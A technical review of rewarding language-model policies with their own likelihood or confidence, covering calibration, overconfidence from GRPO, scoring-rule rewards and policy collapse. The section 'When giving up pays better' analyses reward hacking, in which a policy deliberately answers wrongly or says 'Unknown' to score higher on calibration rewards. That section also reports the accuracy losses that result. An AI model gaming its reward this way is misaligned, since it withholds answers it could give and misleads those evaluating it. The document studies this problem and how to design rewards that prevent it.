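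Temperature is one likely reason why selection nevertheless helped Huang and colleagues. Zenn and Geiping's within-question comparison used a temperature of 0.25, which raises each token probability to the fourth power before rescaling and so almost eliminates unlikely tokens. At temperature 1, some answers go wrong because of one odd token, and selecting by likelihood can remove these answers. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) supports this explanation. It used 100 answers to each of 1,500 maths and common-sense problems, sampled at temperature 1, and concluded that probability works better as a minimum threshold for discarding bad answers than as a quantity to maximise.

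### Length, and what dividing by it does

Because likelihood shrinks with length, a bare guess tends to outscore a careful solution, which is what went wrong with GPT-3.5 on school maths.

Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens removes the penalty on longer answers but can reward padding. Suppose a 50-token answer has an average log-probability of −0.5 per token. If the model then repeats itself for 150 tokens, the repeated tokens are easy to predict and might average −0.02. The total falls from −25 to −28, but the average rises from −0.5 to −0.14, so the padded answer scores higher.

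Kang and colleagues found this bias in practice. Longer responses scored higher on every confidence measure they plotted except self-certainty. Responses that never reached an answer, often because they were repetitive or rambling, also scored higher on length-averaged likelihood.

Whether averaging helps depends on the task. Huang and colleagues generally got larger gains with it than without it. In *Surface Form Competition* (2021), Holtzman, West and colleagues had GPT-3 answer multiple-choice questions by choosing among the options by likelihood. Averaging raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, where the options are continuations of a passage, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on a set of easy science questions.

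### One answer, many phrasings

A model assigns a likelihood to each exact string, so the probability of a correct answer can be split among several strings that mean the same thing. Suppose the right answer to a sum is 102, and a model gives "102" a probability of 0.25, "102." 0.20, "It is 102" 0.15 and the wrong answer "112" 0.40. The most likely string is wrong, even though the right answer has a total probability of 0.60.

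Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In their example, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the model must choose what he should use. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list, and rank "whirlpool bath" below "puddle". To correct for this, they divide each option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:". This is again a likelihood ratio, and the reference is the same model with a less informative prompt. The correction raised GPT-3's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag.

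Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that competition between phrasings cannot change the choice if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. With "102" and "112" as the options, 0.35 lies outside them and the gap is 0.15, so competition could have decided the result. Listing the options in the prompt and including a couple of worked examples moves most of the probability onto the options. With instruction-tuned models, competition could then have affected at most 5% of the answers. However, accuracy didn't always improve, and it fell substantially for some models without instruction tuning. Competition evidently wasn't the only reason that choosing the most likely option gave wrong answers.

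Listing the options doesn't help when a model writes out its reasoning, because a correct result may have thousands of possible derivations that split its probability, while a common mistake may have one standard wording. A majority vote avoids this problem by counting all the responses that end in the same answer, which estimates the answer's total probability. This probably explains much of why voting beat self-certainty in Kang and colleagues' results.

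A model can also give common wording a higher likelihood than the right answer. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes GPT-4 decoding messages written in a simple cipher. It got 51% right when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. The correct decoding doesn't depend on how natural the message sounds, so a score that favours natural messages will sometimes favour the wrong one.

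### When the likeliest text is empty

The most extreme failure comes from machine translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) used a search guaranteed to find the model's most likely translation of a sentence. For more than half of the sentences in an English–German test set, that translation was the empty string. Beam search had masked this because it usually missed the most likely output, even with 100 beams. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, similarly reports that the quality of beam search translations peaked at ten beams and that with more beams they became too short.

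The problem persists in larger language models. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) used exact search to find LLaMA-7B's most likely response to each of 1,000 instructions, and 70.7% of these responses were empty. For two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. Some of the other most likely responses repeated the prompt.

Yoshida and colleagues show that even a perfect model can give bad outputs the highest probability. Suppose a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and that one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten bad texts, such as an empty string. A perfect model gives each bad text a probability of $10^{-13}$ and each good abstract about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Each bad text is then far likelier than any single good abstract, although someone sampling from the model would almost never see a bad text.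 The more good answers a prompt has, the less probability each of them gets. Consistent with this, the translation model's likeliest output was empty more often for longer inputs, even though the probability of the empty string fell as the input grew.

Best-of-N can work even when the highest-scoring possible text is useless, partly because fifty samples will rarely include such a text. Training on the score can still push the policy toward it.

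Even when a model is trained on clean data, its most likely output can be strange. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 11 million times more likely than any particular sequence with 60 heads. Yet 100 real tosses will almost always give roughly 60 heads, because there are so many such sequences. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) argues that good text similarly tends to have a log-likelihood close to the average for the model's own samples, not close to the maximum. Human ratings fit this account. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), 146 crowdworkers rated 100 sentences, and the ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell, a pattern the paper calls the likelihood trap.

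The coin also helps explain how a model can give unfamiliar data a higher likelihood than its training data. All heads looks nothing like the usual sequences, but it is more likely than any one of them. Something similar may explain why the image model Glow gave unfamiliar pictures higher likelihoods in Grathwohl and colleagues' tests. Text may behave differently, but a high likelihood doesn't guarantee that a response resembles anything in the training data.

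### Which tasks show agreement

Zenn and Geiping's results give the clearest breakdown by task.

| Benchmark | Likelihood and correctness across questions | Among answers to one question |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH500) | Strong positive correlation | Positive on average |
| Science, medicine, general knowledge, code | Usually positive but weaker | About zero on average |
| Following formatting instructions (IFEval) | Often strongly negative before post-training, slightly positive after it | About zero on average |

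The agreement was stronger where the model was already accurate, both across benchmarks and across questions. Likelihood ranked answers better when more of the 32 were correct. It is therefore least reliable on questions the model usually gets wrong, which is where a reward is most useful. A single short answer also helps. When Yoshida and colleagues found that the original LLaMA's likeliest response was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with one answer.

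*Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) reports that a translation's likelihood still correlates only weakly with its quality, even in recent language models. The paper fixes this by training the model so that its likelihoods correlate with measured quality. After this training, likelihood matched or beat some systems built specifically to judge translations. So likelihood can be a good quality score, but here the model first had to be trained with an outside measure of quality.

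Evidence from open-ended writing gives little support for choosing the likeliest text. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) reports that human raters gave beam search the lowest average score of any generation method they rated, 2.0 out of 5. Contrastive search got 2.3, and human writing got 3.26.

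## Is a well-calibrated policy a reliable judge of its own answers?

Zenn and Geiping found that across different questions, likelier answers were usually right more often, but this mostly didn't hold among answers to the same question. Research on calibration helps explain the difference, because a model's confidence can match its accuracy perfectly and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Pretraining favours calibration, reinforcement learning tends to damage it, and the training methods that restore it require information about which answers are correct.

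### Calibration and ranking come apart

If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence are correct, and the same holds at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. It sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

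$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. This is the same as ranking accuracy, except that the two answers can come from different questions.

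Two made-up models show how far the measures can diverge. The ECE values assume ten bins of equal width.

| Confidence | Share of answers that are right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every answer | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 for right answers, 0.95 for wrong ones | 50% | 0.47 | 1 |

The first model's confidence is useless as a reward in GRPO, because identical scores give advantages of zero. The second model's confidence works as well as a perfect checker, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns scores of 0.99 and 0.95 into the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. A third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so it reflects both calibration and ranking. Lower is better, and the first model scores 0.24 and the second 0.45, so choosing a reward by Brier score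 would mean choosing the first model's confidence, which can't rank answers.

Recalibrating a single score need not change how it ranks responses, since any increasing function of the score keeps the order. Temperature can change the ranking because it acts on every token separately. Suppose a response begins with A (probability 0.4) or B (0.6). After A the response ends, and after B comes either C (0.6) or D (0.4). The response "A" has a likelihood of 0.40 and "BC" has 0.36. A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability before rescaling, which gives "A" 0.31 and "BC" 0.48, so "BC" now ranks above "A".

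### What pretraining calibrates

Next-token training penalises miscalibration. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 on a set of yes-or-no questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696, and lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that pretraining is unlikely to leave such easy improvements unmade. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

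But the loss measures how well the model predicts text, not whether that text is true. A model that repeats a common misconception as often as its training text does is perfectly calibrated as a predictor of that text. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge a related condition. For a model to be calibrated on a trivia test, its loss must be hard to reduce on that test's questions and answers, not just on the training data as a whole.

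They focus on whole answers. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. The theory predicts good calibration if the network can predict the distribution of its answers before writing anything. In over 650 evaluations, pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. They were poorly calibrated on maths problems when they reasoned step by step, because a model can't predict where its reasoning will end. On school maths they were underconfident, since their most common answer was almost always right but many samples gave a different one.

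This kind of confidence is the total probability of an answer, summed over all its phrasings, which a majority vote also estimates. It is the same for every response that ends in that answer, and it doesn't require the likelihood of any particular string to be meaningful.

### Early evidence on self-evaluation

The best-known early study is by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They gave pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that each answer was a single token. The largest models were well calibrated, even on questions designed to mislead. But the results depended heavily on the format, and replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration.

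For open-ended questions, the model wrote an answer and then judged whether that answer was true or false. The probability it assigned to "True" is called P(True). Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its AUROC. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were substantially more accurate than the rest, especially for larger models. But the models judged their own answers less well than answers from smaller models, which is a drawback for a reward that relies on the policy judging its own output.

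Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. A model trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.61 on a story-completion task. Even a perfect predictor of this kind would be useless as a reward in GRPO, because it gives every answer to a question the same score.

A policy trained on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated in the same study, although raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) became a standard reference for this loss of calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that instruction tuning and human feedback hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. The 2026 paper also cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more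 confident in an answer when it is presented as their own output than when it comes from a user.

### How reinforcement learning produces overconfidence

Imagine a policy that can narrow a type of question down to two answers, the first of which is right 60% of the time. For next-token training, the best probability for the first answer is 0.6. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, writing the first answer with probability $q$ earns

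$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

on average, which is highest at $q = 1$. The ideal policy is always certain and still wrong 40% of the time. A weak KL penalty hardly changes this. Starting from 0.6 with $\beta = 0.04$, the optimum is about 0.996.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, make the stronger claim that without an entropy bonus, every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. This isn't quite right, since splitting the probability between two correct responses earns the same reward. But nothing in the reward discourages putting it all on one. During GRPO training on maths problems, Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its ECE, computed using only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

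GRPO can cause overconfidence even when the reward is designed to prevent it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025), a model predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and the predictions in a group are all close to it. Raising a prediction by 0.01 gains about 0.0125 if the outcome happens and loses about 0.05 if it doesn't. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, the gain and loss cancel, so predictions stay at 0.8. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the gain and loss the same size. The upward push is then four times as strong, because the outcome happens four times as often as it doesn't, and predictions climb towards certainty.

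Bereket and Leskovec confirmed this by training Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. Standard GRPO gave an ECE of 0.29, and removing the division by the standard deviation lowered it to 0.04. AUROC rose slightly, from 0.69 to 0.72. On simulated data, GRPO pushed predictions to the lowest or highest value allowed, which erases most of the differences needed to rank them.

### Measurements on recent models

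Recent studies mostly measure stated confidence, a number the model writes when asked, instead of token probabilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed open conjectures in geometry that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving, then tried to resolve them. On the 87 valid problems, its average confidence was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). Its confidence was far too high (ECE 0.513) but still informative (AUROC 0.714). It resolved 4 of the 17 problems with a confidence of at least 75%, and only 5 of the other 70. Nine successes are too few for a precise AUROC, and the study ranks different problems, not competing solutions to one problem.

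The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy depends heavily on the task. GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident and 82% accurate on the question-answering tests in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026). Its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy when it had to recognise AI-generated portraits in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026).

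More accurate models don't always have more useful confidence. On medical questions in *Jev in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Sol made 237 errors and another model, Jev, made 346. But GPT-6 Sol gave a probability of at least 0.9 to 76% of its wrong answers, compared with 14% for Jev. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, much as Kasa and colleagues had found for small text classifiers.

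Reasoning seems to help in some settings. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and accuracy for five reasoning models from 2025, and 0.48 for the other models it tested. Overconfidence grew as tasks became harder. The non-reasoning models also gave multiples of 5% in 91% of cases, so a model scoring several answers to one question will often give some of them the same score. More reasoning effort generally improved calibration in *ConfidenceBench*. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), where models estimated unknown quantities, more effort didn't improve calibration on average, and the models' 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

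### Rewards for accurate confidence

A proper scoring rule is a score for stated probabilities whose expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. For a confidence $q$ in an answer that is right with probability $p$, the Brier score, with a minus sign to make it a reward, has the expected value

$$-(q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $q$, so the best choice is $q = p$. The logarithmic score, which is $\log q$ for a right answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one, has the same optimum.

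*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic score to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to state its confidence in trivia answers. The model wrote an answer first, and training adjusted only how it stated its confidence. The table compares the result with other methods on the same trivia dataset.

| Source of confidence | Uses correctness labels | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
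| Number stated by the untrained model | No | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | No | 0.316 | 0.780 |
| Agreement among several samples | No | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Classifier on hidden representations | Yes | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Rewarding Doubt | Yes | 0.023 | 0.859 |

The untrained model's stated confidence and its token probabilities have similar expected calibration error (ECE), but the token probabilities rank answers much better. For short trivia answers, likelihood therefore contains useful information that ECE doesn't measure. The trained confidence transferred only partly to other subjects, with an AUROC of 0.66 on medical exam questions, compared with 0.51 for the untrained model.

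Rewarding Doubt leaves the answers alone. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trains the answer and the confidence together. It adds the negative Brier score to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

which increases with $p$, so the policy does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

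Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Compared with training on correctness alone, RLCR gave slightly lower accuracy (62.1% vs. 63.0%), a much lower ECE (0.03 vs. 0.37) and a higher AUROC (0.69 vs. 0.50). On six other datasets, average ECE was 0.21 for RLCR, 0.46 for training on correctness alone and 0.40 for the original model. When the RLCR model answered a question several times, weighting the votes by stated confidence beat both a plain majority vote and weighting by likelihood.

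Damani and colleagues also tested the average token probability of the final answer, from the model trained on correctness alone. On HotpotQA it had the highest AUROC of any method, 0.72, with an ECE of 0.36. In a separate experiment on maths, its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. They note that the model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning, which inflates the probability of the final answer. Once the reasoning contains "so the answer is 12", the model will probably repeat the 12 whether or not it is right.

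### When giving up pays better

A proper scoring rule is seriously flawed as the only reward because a policy can score better by giving an answer it knows is wrong. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the policy reports 30% confidence, its expected Brier reward is −0.21. The policy can get 0 by writing "Unknown" with zero confidence instead, because that answer is certain to be marked wrong and the reported confidence is therefore perfectly calibrated.

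Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. They call a reward non-hackable if it favours both honest confidence and the best available answer. The weak form of this property, which allows ties, holds exactly when

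$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \;\text{ for } 0<c<1, \qquad f(0^+) \ge g(0^+)$$

where $0^+$ means confidence approaching zero. To see why the first condition works, call the common ratio $h(c)$. The expected reward $p f(c) + (1-p) g(c)$ then changes with $c$ at the rate $h(c)(c-p)$. Since $h$ is never positive, moving $c$ towards $p$ never lowers the reward. The second condition ensures that a right answer with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. The gap $f-g$ can only grow from there, so a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward.

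RLCR satisfies both conditions. Doubling its Brier term violates the second, because at zero confidence a right answer then earns −1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards on a version of HotpotQA with some passages missing. The table shows accuracy by difficulty and how low the chance of being right must be before a deliberately wrong answer earns more.

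| Reward | Giving up pays below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 0.50 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + logarithmic score | 0.65 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 1.00 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The damage closely matches the theory. Accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on hard questions, and the reward with the higher threshold did more harm. Both hackable rewards that included correctness did much less damage on another dataset, which had easier maths problems.

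The theorem describes the best policy, but problems can still arise during training. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR reduced accuracy on competition maths compared with plain GRPO. They prove that accuracy and calibration conflict while a policy is overconfident, assuming that its more confident responses are more often right. Lowering average confidence then makes those responses less probable, which also lowers accuracy. They address this by applying the correctness reward only to the reasoning and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. With Qwen3-8B, this matched GRPO's accuracy on five maths benchmarks and reduced ECE from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128.

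Training can also reward abstention directly. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value in between for abstaining. Ordinary policy-gradient training was fragile and could end in a policy that always abstained. They replaced average reward with a weighted sum of the log probability of success and the log probability of avoiding an error, which keeps pushing the policy to attempt problems even when it almost always abstains. On AIME problems, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points.

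### Two attempts at the same task

All of these training methods require labels showing which answers are correct. The scoring rule compares the policy's stated confidence with those labels, so the information that corrects the confidence comes from outside the policy. None of the results shows that a policy could have corrected itself. Damani and colleagues used the corrected confidence to choose among answers, which is less demanding than training on it.

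The model may also learn the wrong distinction from the labels. In Ma and colleagues' method, the target for stated confidence is partly the average accuracy of the group of answers sampled for a question. This average is less noisy than a single label and works well for calibration. But it is the same for every answer in the group, so the model can learn to tell a right answer from a wrong one only from the individual labels.

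Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, measured the two abilities separately in a Qwen2.5-7B agent trained to state, at each step of a text game or simulated shopping task, its confidence that the attempt would succeed. In the shopping task, AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.85, and was still 0.81 after correcting for step number and output length. In the two text games it reached only 0.68 and 0.72, and step number and output length alone predicted success better. In the live text game, the trained agent could tell from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was harder for it to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, which is the comparison GRPO makes.

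Token probabilities became less reliable during the same training. At first, low token entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three environments. Training then cut average entropy to about a sixth of its initial value, and the AUROC for predicting success from low entropy ended at 0.43 in the shopping task and 0.40 in one of the games, both worse than chance. The trained agent's token entropy was lowest on steps from failed attempts, even though the reward never used token entropy.

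## What happens to a policy that is rewarded for its own likelihood?

Training lowered token entropy in Hathidara's agent only as a side effect, whereas a likelihood reward makes certainty the explicit goal. Assuming the policy can represent any distribution and training finds the best one, we can derive the outcome exactly. It depends on whether the score comes from a frozen copy of the starting model or from the policy being trained.

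### A frozen copy as the scorer

Suppose the reward is $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where the frozen starting model is also the reference for the KL penalty. Putting this reward into the formula for the KL-penalised optimum gives

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/\beta\big) \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

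The ideal policy is the starting distribution raised to a power and rescaled. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, point out that other researchers were already sampling from this "power distribution" without any training. For a question with three possible answers, it looks like this:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
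| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| $\beta = 1$ (squared) | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ (cubed) | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| $\beta = 0.04$ (26th power) | almost 1 | 0.000002 | almost 0 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, accuracy rises from 50% to 78% if A is right and falls from 30% to 17% if B is right. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so this training makes the policy act on its existing ranking more consistently but can't correct a mistake in that ranking.

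The power applies to the probabilities of whole responses, whereas lowering the temperature applies it to each token's probabilities separately. Suppose a response starts with "P" (probability 0.4), which has one possible continuation, or with "Q" (0.6), which has six equally likely ones. Each full response that starts with "Q" has a probability of 0.1. With a temperature of 0.5, which squares the first token's probabilities, the policy starts with "Q" 69% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses instead lowers this to 27%. Tomihari and Sato prove that the gap between the two methods depends only on how spread out the continuations are. A frozen likelihood reward therefore steers the policy away from openings that leave many ways to continue, whether or not those openings are good.

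### When sharpening helps

Let $c(y)$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\pi_\alpha$ be the starting distribution raised to the power $\alpha$ and rescaled. Accuracy changes with $\alpha$ at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\alpha}[c(y)] \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\alpha}\big(c(y),\, \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Sharpening helps as long as correct responses have a higher log-likelihood than the average response. Tomihari and Sato characterise the gain in true reward using the covariance between true reward and log-likelihood. This covariance is computed under the sharpened policy, so its sign can change as sharpening proceeds.

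A policy might give the right answer to a question a probability of 0.30, one wrong answer 0.35, and seven other wrong answers 0.05 each.

| KL weight $\beta$ | Power $\alpha$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 2 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 38% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 16% |
| 0.04 | 26 | 2% |

Mild sharpening mostly takes probability away from the seven unlikely wrong answers. Stronger sharpening also takes it away from the right answer, because that answer is only the second most likely. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls even though the scorer never changes, so an early gain is weak evidence that more training will help.

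Evidence on real models is mixed. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) reported that sampling approximately from a base model's power distribution gave reasoning accuracy on a par with reinforcement learning. However, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that such samplers don't get close to the power distribution with realistic amounts of compute. In the same paper, training models directly towards that distribution, with $\alpha = 4$, beat ordinary low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suited the task.

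### The live policy as the scorer

If the policy scores its own responses while it trains, the expected reward is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log \pi(y \mid x)] = -H(\pi)$$

which is minus the entropy of the policy. The policy now appears twice, once in choosing the responses and once in scoring them, and the gradient has to account for both:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) + 1\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

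The "+1" comes from the scoring role and disappears because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0. An ordinary policy-gradient update, which treats each score as a fixed number, therefore follows the exact gradient of negative entropy.

If every response has its own logit $\theta_y$, the gradient for that logit is $\pi(y \mid x)\,(\log \pi(y \mid x) + H(\pi))$. The logit rises if the response's probability is above $e^{-H(\pi)}$ and falls if it is below. For three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the threshold is 0.36, so only the first response's logit rises.

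Live scoring also speeds up the sharpening. With an idealised update called the natural policy gradient, each step adds the learning rate $\eta$ times the reward to a response's logit. Without a KL penalty, $k$ steps raise the starting distribution to the power $1 + \eta k$ if the scorer is frozen, and to the power $(1+\eta)^k$ if it is live. With $\eta = 0.1$, the power after 50 steps is 6 for a frozen scorer and 117 for a live one.

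The live objective also has many bad solutions. A policy that answers every question with "potato" has zero entropy, so it earns the highest possible reward. A frozen scorer would give "potato" a low score, but a live scorer uses the policy's current probabilities, which now all favour "potato". Huang and colleagues note that minimising entropy can sharpen a model only if the optimisation starts from that model. The objective itself doesn't refer to what the model originally learned.

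### How large the KL penalty must be

Adding a KL penalty brings the reference back into the live objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log \pi(y \mid x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}}) = (\beta - 1)\,H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$$

When $\beta$ is above 1, the first term rewards entropy, and the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(\beta-1)}$. A frozen scorer has the same optimum when the penalty is $\beta - 1$, so switching to a live scorer changes the optimum as much as lowering the penalty by 1 would.

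| KL weight $\beta$ | Power with a frozen scorer | Power with a live scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.67 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 1.91 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | Infinite |
| 0.5 | 3 | Infinite |

At $\beta = 1$ the entropy term vanishes, and when $\beta < 1$ it penalizes entropy. In both cases the best policy puts all its probability on the reference model's most likely response, assuming there is no tie.

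Below 1, every policy that always gives the same response is a local optimum, because moving a little probability to another response lowers the objective. With exact updates starting from the reference, the policy would still end up at the most likely response. But real updates use a handful of samples, and an unlucky run of samples could leave the policy stuck on a different response.

### What dividing by length changes

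Many experiments reward the average log-probability per token, $\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. With a frozen scorer, the exponent in the optimal policy becomes $1 + 1/(\beta|y|)$, which depends on the response's length. He et al. derive the corresponding formula for one round of training with a changing policy.

If every response has the same length, dividing the reward by length has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by that length. For 300-token responses, $\beta = 0.005$ then acts like 1.5, which is enough to prevent complete collapse with a live scorer. But GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which cancels the division by length. The effective penalty coefficient is then roughly $\beta\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total log-likelihoods in the group. With $\beta = 0.005$, keeping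 $\beta\sigma$ above 1 requires $\sigma$ above 200. As the policy sharpens, its responses become more alike and $\sigma$ tends to shrink, so the penalty weakens relative to the reward.

When responses differ in length, training can change which one is more likely. Suppose a 10-token response has a log-likelihood of −5 and a 100-token response has −20. The reference model makes the short one about 3 million times as likely. But their average log-likelihoods per token are −0.5 and −0.2, so the long one gets the higher reward. With a frozen scorer and $\beta = 0.005$, this difference is large enough to make the long response far more likely than the short one. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the most likely response is the one with the highest average, which may be a long, repetitive text.

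With a live scorer, the policy's role as scorer also no longer cancels out of the gradient and adds the term $\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[1/|y|]$, which pushes towards shorter responses. GRPO omits this term because it treats the scores as fixed numbers, so its updates don't follow the gradient of the expected reward. The expected reward also no longer equals the negative entropy of whole responses.

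### Three results on entropy

Zhang and colleagues analysed how three rewards affect entropy when the training objective has no KL penalty. Two of their proofs assume a tabular softmax policy, which has a separate logit for every choice in every context. Changing the logits for one context therefore has no effect on the others, unlike in a neural network.

- **Negative token entropy.** The expected reward is minus the policy's average token entropy, so maximising the reward means minimising the entropy. This follows directly from the definitions and needs no tabular policy.
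- **Self-certainty.** Raising this score changes each logit in proportion to its probability minus the uniform probability. Likely choices gain and unlikely ones lose, so entropy falls.
- **Average log-likelihood.** This result also assumes natural policy gradient updates, and uses an approximation that holds for small steps:

$$H(\pi_{k+1}) - H(\pi_k) \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_k}\big(\log \pi_k(y \mid x),\, r(x,y)\big)$$

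If likelier responses earn higher rewards, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

The proof for self-certainty describes a different update from GRPO's. The update in the proof differentiates the score itself, while GRPO only uses the score to weight sampled responses. If all responses are one token long, they have the same self-certainty, so every advantage is zero and GRPO leaves the policy unchanged.

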